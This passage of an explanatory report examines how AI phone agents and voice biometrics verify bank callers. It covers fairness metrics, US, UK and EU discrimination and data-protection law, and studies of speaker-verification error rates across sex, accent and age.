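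A bank that wants to treat groups equally must also decide what to make equal. It could equalize the false-refusal rate, so that an honest caller has the same chance of being wrongly refused, say 1%, whether they are older or younger. Or it could equalize precision, so that a flag is just as likely to be right about an older person's account as about a younger person's.

A bank usually can't have both, though each sounds reasonable. Suppose it receives 100,000 calls about older customers' accounts and 100,000 about younger customers', and that impostors target the older customers' accounts ten times as often. The agent refuses 80% of impostors and 1% of genuine customers in each group.

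| | Older customers | Younger customers |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent calls | 1,000 | 100 |
| Genuine calls | 99,000 | 99,900 |
| Impostors refused | 800 | 80 |
| Genuine customers refused | 990 | 999 |
| False-refusal rate | 1% | 1% |
| Precision | 45% | 7% |

The false-refusal rates are equal, but a refusal is about six times as likely to be correct for an older customer's account. This is because the agent encounters far fewer thieves in the younger group and roughly the same number of honest people, not because it is less careful with that group.

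Now suppose the bank insists on equal precision and still wants to stop 80% of impostors in each group. It could raise precision for the younger group to 45%, but the agent could then refuse no more than 99 genuine younger customers, or 0.1%, which would take a much better test. Or it could let precision for the older group fall to 7%, which means refusing 9,990 genuine older customers, or 10%. Either way, a genuine older customer is about ten times as likely to be refused as a genuine younger one.

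The reason is a simple identity:

false-refusal rate = share of impostors refused × odds of fraud × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

If two groups have the same precision and the agent stops the same share of impostors in each, only the odds of fraud differ on the right, so the false-refusal rates must differ by the same factor. The conflict disappears if fraud is equally common in both groups, or if the agent never refuses a genuine customer. The bank could also avoid the conflict by protecting older customers less, but few of them would call that fair. With false refusals at 1% for everyone, precision would be 7% in both groups if the agent caught only about 79 of the 1,000 impostors attacking older customers, instead of 800.

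An accurate expectation can still affect groups unequally. If older customers' accounts attract more fraud, an agent that takes this into account will start with a higher probability of fraud for anyone who calls about one. That probability is correct, but it will lead the agent to turn away more honest older customers.

For identity checks, equal false-refusal rates matter more than equal precision, because they measure how often genuine customers are turned away. Precision should still affect how the agent responds to a flag. It should respond more gently where only 7% of flags are right than where 45% are. A bank should also avoid equalizing the rates by refusing more genuine customers in the group with the lower rate, since that would help nobody.

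Neither measure protects Margaret if the bank chooses its groups badly. An agent could refuse 1% of genuine calls from women and 1% from men and still refuse her nearly every time she phones.

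## What discrimination, credit and biometric law allow

Discrimination law distinguishes two ways a firm can disadvantage a customer. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or race. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that burdens a protected group more than others. UK law calls a similar idea indirect discrimination. A firm can often defend a neutral rule with a good enough reason, but that rarely works for disparate treatment.

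Three imaginary phone agents show where the line falls:

- The instructed agent has a written rule to flag any caller whose voice doesn't fit the sex on the record.
- The self-taught agent has no such rule, but it picked up the habit in training and flags the same callers.
- The voiceprint agent compares each caller with the customer's own earlier recording and ignores sex and origin. It wrongly rejects 4% of genuine customers with a Nigerian accent and 1% of everyone else.

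The instructed agent and the self-taught agent would both stop Margaret for her low voice, but only the instructed agent would do so because somebody at the bank had decided it should. The voiceprint agent would probably accept her if she had enrolled. It would cause more trouble for Chinedu Okafor's cousin, who moved from Lagos at 30.

### US credit law and existing customers

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate against an "applicant" in any aspect of a credit transaction, on grounds that now include race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. Regulation B, the federal rules that implement the Act, also counts anyone who has already received credit as an applicant. The current text, the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, defines a credit transaction as every aspect of a customer's dealings with a lender over new or existing credit, and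 its examples include "investigation procedures". The official commentary adds the administration of accounts. Checking whether a caller owns a credit card account seems to fit this definition, though no court appears to have ruled on an identity check by phone.

Courts disagree about whether the statute itself protects existing customers. The CFPB argued in *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B); Revocations or Unfavorable Changes to the Terms* (2022) that it does, because it entitles an "applicant" to reasons when a lender revokes credit, and a lender can only revoke credit that someone already has. A federal appeals court had reached the same conclusion in an unpublished 1996 decision about a lender that refused a late payment and demanded the whole balance. Trial courts in New York and Virginia had since read "applicant" to mean only people currently seeking credit. The CFPB withdrew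 its opinion in May 2025. The definition in Regulation B is still in force, but a bank could argue that it goes further than the statute allows.

Even where the statute applies, a customer may never learn why an agent refused her. Under Regulation B, a lender that takes adverse action on an existing account, such as closing it, must give the customer its specific reasons within 30 days or tell her how to request them. Those reasons must describe the factors it actually considered. A bank that closed Margaret's credit card account over her voice would therefore have to say so if she asked. If its agent only ended the call, the bank probably wouldn't owe her an explanation, because the definition of adverse action doesn't mention failed identity checks.

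### Accounts outside the credit statute

Regulation B defines credit as a right to defer payment. Margaret's $3,000 would come from a deposit account, which holds her own money, so the credit statute doesn't protect her on that call. The statute would protect her if she called the same agent about a credit card.

The statute also covers some firms that customers wouldn't think of as lenders. According to the commentary, a utility that bills for power after supplying it is a creditor, and a hospital that lets patients pay later is also extending credit. An electricity company's phone agent may therefore have a stricter federal duty than an agent that verifies customers for access to their savings accounts.

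No other federal statute clearly bans sex discrimination in deposit accounts. The public accommodations section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers places such as hotels and restaurants and doesn't mention sex. In 2022 the CFPB announced that it would treat discrimination in any consumer financial product, including deposit accounts, as an unfair practice, but a federal court in Texas struck down that policy in 2023.

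Disabled customers have more protection. The Americans with Disabilities Act names banks among the businesses it covers, and restricts criteria that tend to screen out disabled people unless the business needs those criteria. A customer whose voice changed after throat surgery could try to rely on this, even against a neutral rule.

### Is a mismatch check sex discrimination?

Regulation B forbids a lender to consider sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless the law permits or requires it. An application form may ask for a title such as "Mrs." only if it says that the answer is optional. The instructed agent would use that optional answer to judge how the customer should sound.

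A bank might not avoid liability for sex discrimination by showing that its agent treats the sexes alike, flagging a high-voiced Michael as readily as a low-voiced Margaret. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about employment in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), reasoning that an employer who fires women for being too masculine and men for being too feminine has discriminated against both. Courts often borrow from employment law when they interpret the credit statute. If they did so here, Margaret would need to show only that the agent would have accepted the same voice on a man's account.

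The bank's better defense is that it was checking identity. The closest case is probably *Rosa v. Park West Bank* (2000). Lucas Rosa, whom the court described as a man in traditionally feminine clothes, asked for a loan application, and the loan officer refused to provide one until Rosa went home and changed. A federal appeals court let Rosa's claim under the credit statute proceed because the officer might have served a woman in the same position. But the court added that Rosa would lose if the officer simply couldn't tell whether Rosa was the person in the ID photographs.

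A bank defending the instructed agent would rely on that last point and compare its check to holding a passport next to a face, but the comparison is weak because a title, unlike a passport photo, doesn't describe one particular customer. The agent's written rule also refers to sex, so Margaret wouldn't have to guess at the agent's reasons as Rosa did. If the account were a credit account, she would have a strong claim, but no court appears to have decided a similar case.

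### The 2026 change to Regulation B

For almost fifty years, Regulation B stated that Congress intended an "effects test" for lending. Under that test, a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet as well in a less unequal way. The CFPB published a new rule on April 22, 2026, effective July 21, stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for the effects test. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from NCLC, a consumer law group that opposes the change, sets out the old and new wording.

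The CFPB adopted the draft as proposed after receiving more than 60,000 comments, by NCLC's count. The agency expects lower compliance costs for lenders. According to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, the CFPB also acknowledged that some consumers may face reduced legal protections or greater barriers to credit.

July's change to Regulation B helps the voiceprint agent most. Before then, a bank using it on credit card calls might have had to justify rejecting customers with a Nigerian accent four times as often as others, and to consider alternatives. The regulation no longer requires that. The change doesn't help the instructed agent because disparate treatment is still illegal, as the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* points out.

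It is harder to tell whether the law allows the self-taught agent, because two passages of the commentary suggest different answers. Under one, disparate treatment is illegal "whether or not it results from a conscious intent to discriminate". That seems to cover an agent that reacts to the title on the account, even though nobody told it to. The other forbids proxies for a protected characteristic only if somebody designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people. If the agent had learned to distrust a kind of slang or an address in Glendale, the bank could argue that nobody intended that. The second passage would still forbid what Citi's reviewers did with Armenian surnames, since they chose those names deliberately.

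Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations filed one in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026. They didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime, and written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced the other suit, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group filed in Massachusetts on October 29.

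The main dispute is over the wording of the credit statute. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, partly because that law refers to an action's consequences as well as its motive. Consumer Finance Monitor says that the credit statute lacks the usual wording about consequences and that the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB. NCLC argues that Congress modeled the statute on employment law that already recognized disparate-impact claims, and amended it several times without objecting to the effects test. The statute's history supports the challengers, but the current Court usually gives more weight to the text.

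If the challengers win, banks will still have some protection, because the statute shields a lender that followed an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. A bank might escape liability under this statute for unequal rejections in 2026, but not for those that continued after such a ruling. Mortgage lenders have less protection, because the Fair Housing Act still permits disparate-impact claims about home loans. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on such claims, but NCLC points out that this would not undo the Supreme Court's decision allowing them.

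### Race and ancestry in any contract

Section 1981, an 1866 civil rights law, gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts as white citizens have. It covers a contract's benefits and termination as well as its signing, so it can protect someone who already has a savings account. In a 1987 case brought by a professor of Arab descent, the Supreme Court held that the law covers discrimination based on ancestry or ethnic characteristics, so an Armenian or Nigerian customer could use it. It doesn't cover sex or age, so it wouldn't help Margaret.

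The customer must prove intentional discrimination and, since 2020, that the outcome would have been different but for race. An instruction to distrust Nigerian names would meet both requirements. A customer stopped by the self-taught agent could show that a different name would have changed the result, but would struggle to show that anyone intended it. The customer would have a stronger case if the bank had found the pattern in its own tests and kept using the agent. The voiceprint agent's unequal error rates wouldn't be enough on their own.

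Few cases about access to bank accounts have advanced far in court. Seyfarth's *18th Annual Workplace Class Action Report* (2022) describes a claim by non-citizens that BBVA discriminated against them when they tried to open accounts online. An appeals court revived the claim in 2021, but decided only that the plaintiffs were entitled to sue.

Bank of America confused permanent with temporary proof of residency and closed the account of an Iranian citizen living in the United States. He sued under Section 1981, the credit statute and two California laws. In *Nia v. Bank of America, N.A.* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that sanctions law barred his claims because it protects banks from liability for steps they take in good faith to comply with it. Bloomberg (2024) reported that the trial judge had earlier found nothing to suggest "even a whiff of dishonest intent" in the bank's policy. A bank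 that doubted a caller's identity because of their accent couldn't easily use the same defense, since verifying a caller's identity isn't sanctions compliance.

### Gender identity

On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew its view that the credit statute protects transgender customers as such. The withdrawn document, *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B); Discrimination on the Bases of Sexual Orientation* (2021), had interpreted sex discrimination to include discrimination based on gender identity or on not conforming to sex stereotypes. The agency issued nothing in its place, according to *Gender Identity, Fair Lending and the CFPB*, a blog post by the software company Temenos. The CFPB has also removed a reference to LGBTQIA+-owned businesses from its rules on small-business lending data.

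The withdrawal doesn't settle what the statute means. *Bostock* held that firing someone for being transgender is sex discrimination, and a court could apply the same reasoning to lending. The CFPB now seems unlikely to bring such a case, but a customer can still sue. The withdrawal doesn't affect Margaret, because a woman can claim ordinary sex discrimination if an agent stops her for sounding like a man.

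### State law

State law can cover both deposit accounts and disparate impact. California's Unruh Act applies to businesses of every kind and defines sex to include gender identity. Margaret could use it against the instructed agent, whether the call was about savings or a credit card. The Act generally requires intentional discrimination, so it would be less useful against the voiceprint agent.

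According to NCLC, every state except Mississippi has some law on credit discrimination, and some of these laws allow disparate-impact claims. NCLC counts California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may break state law, whatever the CFPB says about the federal statute.

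New Jersey has gone furthest in codifying disparate-impact liability. Its rule of December 15, 2025, covers public accommodations, contracting and home lending, and it addresses automated decision tools. If a bank's phone service falls into one of those categories, a customer could challenge the voiceprint agent's unequal error rates even on a savings account, though nobody appears to have done so.

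The rule may not survive a court challenge. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports that the industry group sued in federal court on September 3. The group argues that the rule pushes lenders to consider race, in violation of federal law, and that it allows claims based on national or census figures instead of data on a lender's own applicants. The second objection matters for a phone agent because a gap measured in national speech data might not exist among a particular bank's customers. Romero's article gives only the industry's description of the rule, and no judge had ruled on it when the article was published.

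A few states also regulate voiceprints. Illinois requires a firm to get written consent before it collects one, and lets people sue for damages. But it exempts financial institutions covered by the federal financial privacy law, so the requirement covers a phone company or a shop but not most banks. It isn't clear whether software that only guesses a caller's sex creates a voiceprint. A McDonald's drive-through assistant allegedly analyzed customers' pitch and inferred their age, gender and accent. A federal judge in Illinois let a claim over it go ahead in 2022, but that was not a final ruling.

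### The Equality Act in the UK

In the UK, one statute, the Equality Act 2010, covers most of these questions. It forbids service providers from discriminating by refusing a service, offering it on worse terms or causing a customer some other detriment. It applies to both savings and credit, and its protected characteristics include sex, race, gender reassignment and disability.

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favorably because of a protected characteristic. A firm generally can't justify it, however good its reasons. In 2004 the House of Lords applied this rule to British immigration officers at Prague airport, who had questioned Roma travelers more skeptically than others because Roma were more likely to claim asylum. The court held that this was direct race discrimination even if the generalization was true. A UK bank therefore couldn't use accurate fraud statistics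 to defend being more suspicious of customers with Nigerian names.

Margaret's claim against the instructed agent is less certain. She would compare herself with a man who has the same voice, whom the agent would have accepted. The bank would say that it holds men and women to the same standard, and a 1996 Court of Appeal decision gives it some support. The court let a supermarket dismiss a man for wearing a ponytail that a woman could have worn, because the dress code required a conventional appearance from both sexes. But in 2017 the same court held that a mixed school discriminated against both boys and girls by separating them, since the law protects each pupil individually. The 2017 reasoning fits Margaret better, because she loses access to her account even if a high-voiced man would also lose his.

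The bank's legal position would not change much if the agent had learned to use demographic expectations without being told to. UK courts accept that direct discrimination can be unconscious, and the bank is responsible for the service it provides. If a customer proves facts that suggest discrimination, the bank must prove that there was none, which might be difficult if it can't explain its model's decisions.

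Indirect discrimination can occur when a rule or practice applies to everyone but puts people with a protected characteristic, including the customer, at a particular disadvantage. The rule is lawful if the firm can show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. A customer challenging the voiceprint agent would show the 4% and 1% rejection rates, but wouldn't have to explain why they differ. The Supreme Court established this in 2017, in a case about a civil service test that ethnic minority and older candidates failed more often for unknown reasons.

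Indirect discrimination would also be the natural claim for someone like Miss A, whom Lloyds locked out of her account because her voice didn't fit her title. An agent that compares voices with titles can put a transgender customer at a disadvantage without knowing that she is transgender. The Act protects anyone who proposes to undergo, is undergoing or has undergone a process of reassigning their sex, and doesn't require surgery. In 2025 the Supreme Court held that "sex" in the Act means biological sex, but gender reassignment remains a separate ground.

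Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, so the argument would be about proportionality. A court asks whether the measure serves that aim, whether a less harmful measure would work, and whether the benefit justifies the harm. A bank that blocked accounts over a mismatch would do badly on all three questions if, as in the earlier example, it stopped about 50 genuine callers for each impostor. A bank that only asked for approval in its app would do much better, but it would still have to explain why it didn't ask everyone who made the same risky payment.

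The rules on age are much looser. The Act's exception for financial services lets a bank treat customers differently because of age, provided that any risk assessment involving their age uses relevant information from a source it can reasonably rely on. So a bank may run extra checks on customers over 80. It could probably also estimate age from a customer's voice, but it would need better evidence than an employee's impression that a customer like Mr F, whose accounts Santander blocked, sounded too young.

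Disabled customers can also ask for reasonable adjustments. For example, someone whose voice has changed after cancer treatment could ask to verify by app or code.

### What an ombudsman decision establishes

The Financial Ombudsman Service decides what is fair and reasonable in an individual complaint. It takes the law into account, but only a court can make a binding finding that a bank broke the Equality Act. The ombudsman's decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it, but it doesn't bind other banks or other ombudsmen in similar cases.

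The Lloyds decision therefore doesn't make it illegal in the UK to compare a customer's voice with their title, but it shows that a bank that blocks an account on that basis is likely to lose a complaint and pay compensation. The financial regulator also expects firms to learn from the ombudsman's decisions about them, so Lloyds would find it hard to defend an AI agent that repeated the mistake.

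### EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts biometric data used to identify someone in a special category, along with health data and data revealing racial or ethnic origin. A firm may not process such data unless an exception applies. For voiceprints, the exception is usually explicit consent. The customer must be free to refuse, so the firm has to offer another way to verify identity.

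In 2019, when the UK was still in the EU, its data protection regulator ordered the tax authority, HMRC, to delete the voiceprints of about five million people who hadn't given valid consent. HMRC had collected about seven million voiceprints by telling callers to repeat a phrase, without making clear that they could decline.

Estimating a caller's sex or age doesn't fall into a special category, because neither is on the list and the estimate doesn't identify anyone. The law therefore treats the voiceprint agent more strictly than the instructed agent, even though the voiceprint agent judges Margaret by her own voice. Inferring a caller's ethnic origin from an accent could fall into a special category, because the EU's Court of Justice has held that these categories can include data that reveals a sensitive trait indirectly.

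The instructed agent raises a legal problem because it relies on the customer's recorded title. In January 2025 the same court ruled on the French railway company SNCF, which had made customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when they bought tickets online. The court found that SNCF didn't need a title to perform the contract, and cited the risk of discrimination based on gender identity. A bank could argue that it needs the title to detect fraud, which the GDPR recognizes as a legitimate interest where the processing is strictly necessary. It would be hard for the bank to show strict necessity, because the likelihood ratio is somewhere between 2 and 20 and the bank can ask for approval through an app.

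The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It permits them only in certain cases, such as with explicit consent or when a contract requires them, and the customer can usually ask for a human to review the decision. Locking a customer out of her money while she is abroad is probably significant enough to count, though asking her for approval in an app probably isn't. A bank can't always avoid these restrictions by having an employee carry out the decision. In 2023 the court held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision where lenders drew heavily on it, and a vendor's fraud score might count in the same way.

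Separate EU directives forbid race and sex discrimination in services. In 2015 the Court of Justice considered a case about a Bulgarian electricity company that had mounted its meters out of reach in a mainly Roma district because it suspected people there of tampering. The court held that the woman who complained could claim even though she wasn't Roma. On that reasoning, customers who aren't Armenian but have surnames like Christian or Bryan could complain about a surname rule aimed at Armenians.

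### The EU AI Act

Since February 2, 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that use biometric data to infer individuals' race, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. Sex and age aren't on that list. An agent that classified callers by race from their voices would break the ban, but it isn't clear whether identifying a Nigerian accent counts as inferring race.

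High-risk uses rank below the banned ones and bring duties such as testing the data for bias, keeping logs and arranging human oversight. They include biometric categorization by a protected characteristic, so software that estimates a caller's sex probably counts as high-risk. The high-risk list excludes biometric verification whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. The voiceprint agent fits that exclusion, but the instructed agent doesn't fit it well because it sorts callers into male and female before it decides anything about identity.

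Banks may cite the Act's exemption for detecting financial fraud, but it belongs to the entry on credit scoring, not biometrics. They have a somewhat better argument in the preamble, which says that biometric systems used solely for cybersecurity and data protection should not count as high-risk. A bank would still have to persuade a regulator that guessing a caller's sex is such a security measure.

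An agent that learned on its own to sort callers by sex may not count as a biometric categorization system under the EU AI Act. The Act defines these systems by their purpose, and nobody built this agent for that purpose. Regulators haven't yet said how they would treat a general model that sorts callers this way anyway.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed on December 2, 2027, for uses on this list. Some transparency duties kept the August 2026 date. Firms must tell people when they are talking to an AI, unless it's obvious, and when a system is categorizing them biometrically. Systems that the law permits for detecting crime are exempt. Unless that exemption applies, a European bank couldn't run the instructed agent's check in secret.

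### The three agents compared

In the table, "settled" means that a statute, regulation or court decision resolves the point. "Untested" means that no court or regulator appears to have ruled on a comparable phone check.

| | Instructed agent | Self-taught agent | Voiceprint agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit account | Lender may not consider sex (settled); whether an identity check counts (untested) | Conscious intent not required (settled); a model's own habits (untested) | Regulation B permits unequal error rates (two lawsuits pending) |
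| US deposit account | No clear federal ban for sex; state law may forbid it (untested) | Section 1981 requires intent for race (settled); whose intent counts (untested) | Section 1981 doesn't reach it (settled); state impact rules might (untested) |
| UK | Probably direct sex discrimination (untested) | Unconscious bias counts (settled); a model's bias (untested) | Bank must justify a particular disadvantage (settled); whether it could (untested) |
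| EU | Probably high-risk from December 2027 (untested) | May fall outside biometric categorization (untested) | Usually needs explicit consent (settled); not high-risk if it only verifies identity (settled) |

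## Is comparing a caller with their own recorded voice fairer?

A bank that uses speaker verification compares the caller's voice with a recording of Margaret, so it doesn't need any view about how 71-year-old women sound. Whether this is fairer in practice depends on how often the software rejects genuine customers and whether it rejects those in some groups more often than others.

### From a recording to a decision

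Enrolment starts with another kind of identity check, because otherwise a thief could enrol their own voice on Margaret's account. The bank then records her, and a neural network turns the recording into a voiceprint, a list of a few hundred numbers. Developers train the network on recordings of thousands of people until it produces similar lists for recordings of the same person and different lists for recordings of different people.

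On a later call, the network computes a second list from the caller's speech, and the software scores how similar the two lists are. One common score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. If voiceprints had only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. The bank accepts callers who score above a threshold.

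Two recordings of Margaret won't score exactly 1, because her phone, her health and the background noise vary. Some strangers will also sound quite like her. The scores of genuine callers and impostors therefore overlap, so any threshold will refuse some genuine callers or accept some impostors. Developers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false refusal and false acceptance rates are the same. An equal error rate of 50% is no better than guessing at random.

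Shangguan, Xu and Wang (2026), in *OpenSVBench*, cite a system with an equal error rate of 0.14% on a standard test that uses interviews and other media recordings. But when they ran 18 public systems on 9.15 million pairs of recordings, covering 11 conditions such as noise, distance and accent, the best system averaged 9.96%. They didn't adjust any system to the conditions, whereas a bank's supplier presumably would.

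Short recordings caused many of the errors. On one set of recordings, the average equal error rate was 31.2% with half a second of speech and 4.7% with three seconds. On a Chinese set, it fell from 36.1% to 15.6%. The call-centre product described earlier needs between half a second and three seconds of speech, so a bank should find out how much the product's accuracy improves over that range.

### One threshold for everyone

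A bank normally applies one threshold to all its customers, and groups with the same equal error rate can have very different error rates at that threshold. The table shows three invented groups. In each, the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.10, and genuine callers score 0.50 higher than impostors on average.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of genuine callers | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
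| Average score of impostors | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Equal error rate | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Genuine callers refused at a threshold of 0.50 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Impostors accepted at a threshold of 0.50 | 0.13% | 0.02% | 2.3% |

The software separates genuine callers from impostors equally well in all three groups, so comparing equal error rates would show no disparity. But the bank refuses genuine callers in Group B about three times as often as those in Group A. It hardly ever refuses genuine callers in Group C, but an impostor is 17 times as likely to get into a Group C account as a Group A account.

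The bank could correct this by using a threshold of 0.45 for Group B and 0.60 for Group C, but it would then have to assign every customer to a group. If it assigned them by title, it would judge Margaret's calls by a threshold chosen for women in general. That would bring back the demographic expectation that speaker verification was supposed to avoid.

### Evidence on sex and accent

*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 400 studies of speech software. It traces unequal errors to training recordings that favour some kinds of speaker, to design choices, and to uses the designers didn't expect. One of its examples, which matters for any phone agent, is that the codecs that compress speech for phone lines degrade women's voices more than men's.

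Speaker recognition has long performed differently for women and men. In a 2013 competition for speaker recognition on mobile devices, all 12 entries did worse with women, and the average error rate was 49% higher for women than for men. The training recordings had two men for every woman. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (Hutiri and Ding, 2022) describes the competition and says that researchers largely stopped reporting results by group once neural networks became the dominant method.

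Hutiri and Ding tested two public models on recordings of celebrities from YouTube. In the hardest version of the test, each impostor had the same sex and nationality as the person they were compared with. The table gives some error rates at one shared threshold, as multiples of the rates for American men.

| Speakers | Number of people | False acceptances | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| American men | 431 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
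| American women | 368 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| British men | 127 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| British women | 88 | 7.9 | 0.6 |
| Indian men | 15 | 6.7 | 0.5 |
| Indian women | 11 | 13.0 | 1.2 |

The paper describes these figures as multiples of the overall rates, but the real baseline seems to be American men. Their figure is exactly 1 for both rates, and almost every other large group has more false acceptances.

Most of these groups resemble Group C. The models refused British women access to their own accounts less often than American men, but let other British women into those accounts about eight times as often. If a bank's system behaved like this, Margaret's main problem would be weaker protection from thieves. The models did worse on both counts for Indian women, though a sample of 11 people is too small to give a precise figure.

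Estevez and Ferrer (2022) found a likely cause in *Study on the Fairness of Speaker Verification Systems on Underrepresented Accents*. They used clips of equal length from 159 men from nine countries, and checked by ear that the speakers from India and the non-English-speaking countries had a noticeable accent. One standard system scored pairs of different Indian speakers as much more alike than pairs of different American speakers. At the shared threshold, it wrongly accepted 8.6% of the Indian pairs, about ten times the American rate. The system could still tell Indian speakers apart fairly well, but their scores were too high for that threshold.

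Giving each nationality equal weight in the final stage of training, along with a better method of adjusting the scores, reduced false acceptances to 0.5% for Indian accents and 0.3% for American ones, with false refusals at 10.8% and 7.6%. Estevez and Ferrer think the remaining difference may be due to the particular speakers they chose. When they left Indian speakers out of the final stage of training, the improvement for Indian accents disappeared. A supplier that has balanced its data for India therefore can't assume the result will hold for Nigeria.

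Accents still cause trouble for newer systems. In Shangguan and colleagues' tests, accent and dialect were the second-hardest condition, with an average equal error rate of 24.8%. Even the strongest systems had rates of about 20% to 22%. These figures combine English accents with Chinese dialects and don't compare one accent group with another, so a bank can't use them to predict whether Okafor's cousin would fare worse than Okafor. But they suggest that a low error rate on celebrity interviews is a poor guide to how well a system would work for either of them.

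Evidence on race is thinner. *Exploring racial and gender disparities in voice biometrics* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested one commercial product and five research systems on 300 people, and found that average accuracy could be 12% lower for Latinx speakers than for white speakers. The tests used voice sounds other than speech, and the systems had to pick a speaker out of a group rather than check one claimed identity.

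### Do women still fare worse?

The most recent comparison shows no consistent disadvantage for women. In *InterBias-SV*, Kamel, Dutta and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on volunteers' recordings. In clean audio, the equal error rates for women and men differed by 0.86 percentage points on average. Nine models did better with women and three with men.

The gap was wider in all nine noisy conditions, ranging from 1.2 to 4.9 points. It was widest with other voices in the background, where the average error rate was 27.0% for women and 23.6% for men. Men did worse in some other kinds of noise.

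Much of this widening could be chance. Kamel and colleagues used 5,000 comparisons for each sex in clean audio but only 555 in each noisy condition. Even if the true rates for women and men were identical, samples of those sizes would produce gaps averaging about half a point in clean audio and two points in noise. Only the 4.9-point gap is much larger than that. They also measured each sex at its own threshold, so their results don't show which callers a bank would refuse if it used one threshold for everyone.

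Five of the 12 models were not trained to tell speakers apart and had far higher error rates than the others, so a bank would have no reason to buy one of them.

### Separating identity from sex

Removing all information about sex from the voiceprint would be one way to treat women and men more equally, but it would also remove some of what makes individual speakers recognisable. Pitch and resonance reveal a speaker's sex, but they also help to distinguish one woman from another. Margaret's low pitch, for example, may be the most distinctive thing about her voice.

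*Fair-Gate* (Qu, Todisco and colleagues, 2026) sorts this information instead of deleting it. Its network describes each moment of speech with a set of features, and a gate splits each feature's value between two branches. The gate might send 80% of a value to the identity branch and 20% to the sex branch, so nothing is lost at this stage.

During training, the identity branch learns to recognise speakers and the sex branch learns to predict their sex. Training penalises the identity branch if software can still predict sex from its voiceprints, and again if the branch recognises one sex better than the other. The second penalty discourages shortcuts that work for only one sex in the training data. A third penalty applies when the two branches produce similar outputs. On a real call, the system uses only the identity branch and never estimates the caller's sex.

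Qu and colleagues compared Fair-Gate with a standard model on three versions of the celebrity test. The inequality score in the table combines the gaps between women and men in false acceptances and false refusals at one shared threshold. A score of 0 means no gap.

| Test | Equal error rate, standard | Equal error rate, Fair-Gate | Inequality, standard | Inequality, Fair-Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
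| Original, 40 speakers | 1.12% | 0.92% | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Extended, 1,251 speakers | 1.34% | 1.11% | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Hard, impostors of the same sex and nationality | 2.62% | 2.25% | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Fair-Gate made fewer errors in every test and was more equal in the two large ones. It was less equal in the smallest, where a few speakers can change the result. Qu and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, penalising the standard model whenever software could predict sex from its voiceprints. This didn't make the model more equal in any test, but it didn't make it less accurate either. The evidence that hiding sex damages recognition comes from earlier work in which researchers tried harder to hide it.

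At a threshold that let through 1% of impostors in the hard test, Fair-Gate refused about 4.5% of genuine women and 3.8% of genuine men. (The paper calls these false acceptances, but the rates are too high for that threshold, so the labels for the two kinds of error appear to be reversed.) Without the penalty for recognising one sex better, the rates were 5.6% and 4.5%, so the penalty reduced wrongful refusals for both sexes and narrowed the gap between them.

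Fair-Gate's training still depends on demographic guesses, because other software labelled each speaker as male or female. That software could easily mislabel a woman with Margaret's voice. Nobody appears to have tested whether Fair-Gate helps people like her, or transgender speakers, as much as it helps women and men on average.

### When a voice changes after enrolment

A customer can fail a comparison with her own voice if the recording is out of date. *VoxAging* (2025) presents a set of English and Mandarin recordings of the same people over the years. It reports that error rates rise with the time between recordings, but start lower and rise more slowly in better models.

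A recording of a caller's voice can become harder to match within months. *From Voiceprints to User Entities* (2026) used repeated recordings of 373 people and set a threshold that let through about 2% of impostors. In ordinary recordings made in bedrooms and dormitories, one model rejected 16.4% of genuine samples within a day of enrolment and 29.7% after 60 to 100 days. A stronger model rejected far fewer, but its rate also rose, from 5.2% to 13.0%. Each person had enrolled with a single utterance, so a bank that collected more speech might see fewer false rejections.

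A long gap since enrolment is a separate problem from old age. Kamel and colleagues passed recordings through a common phone codec and compared age groups. The average equal error rate was 12.1% for young speakers, 14.8% for middle-aged speakers and 13.5% for older speakers. Based on these figures, Margaret's age alone would be a small disadvantage compared with having an old recording.

Emotion can also change a voice enough to cause verification errors. When Kamel and colleagues compared actors' neutral speech with other neutral speech, the average equal error rate was 8.3%, but it rose to 25.6% when they compared it with fearful speech. A customer who enrols when calm may therefore fail the check when she phones in a panic about a stolen card.

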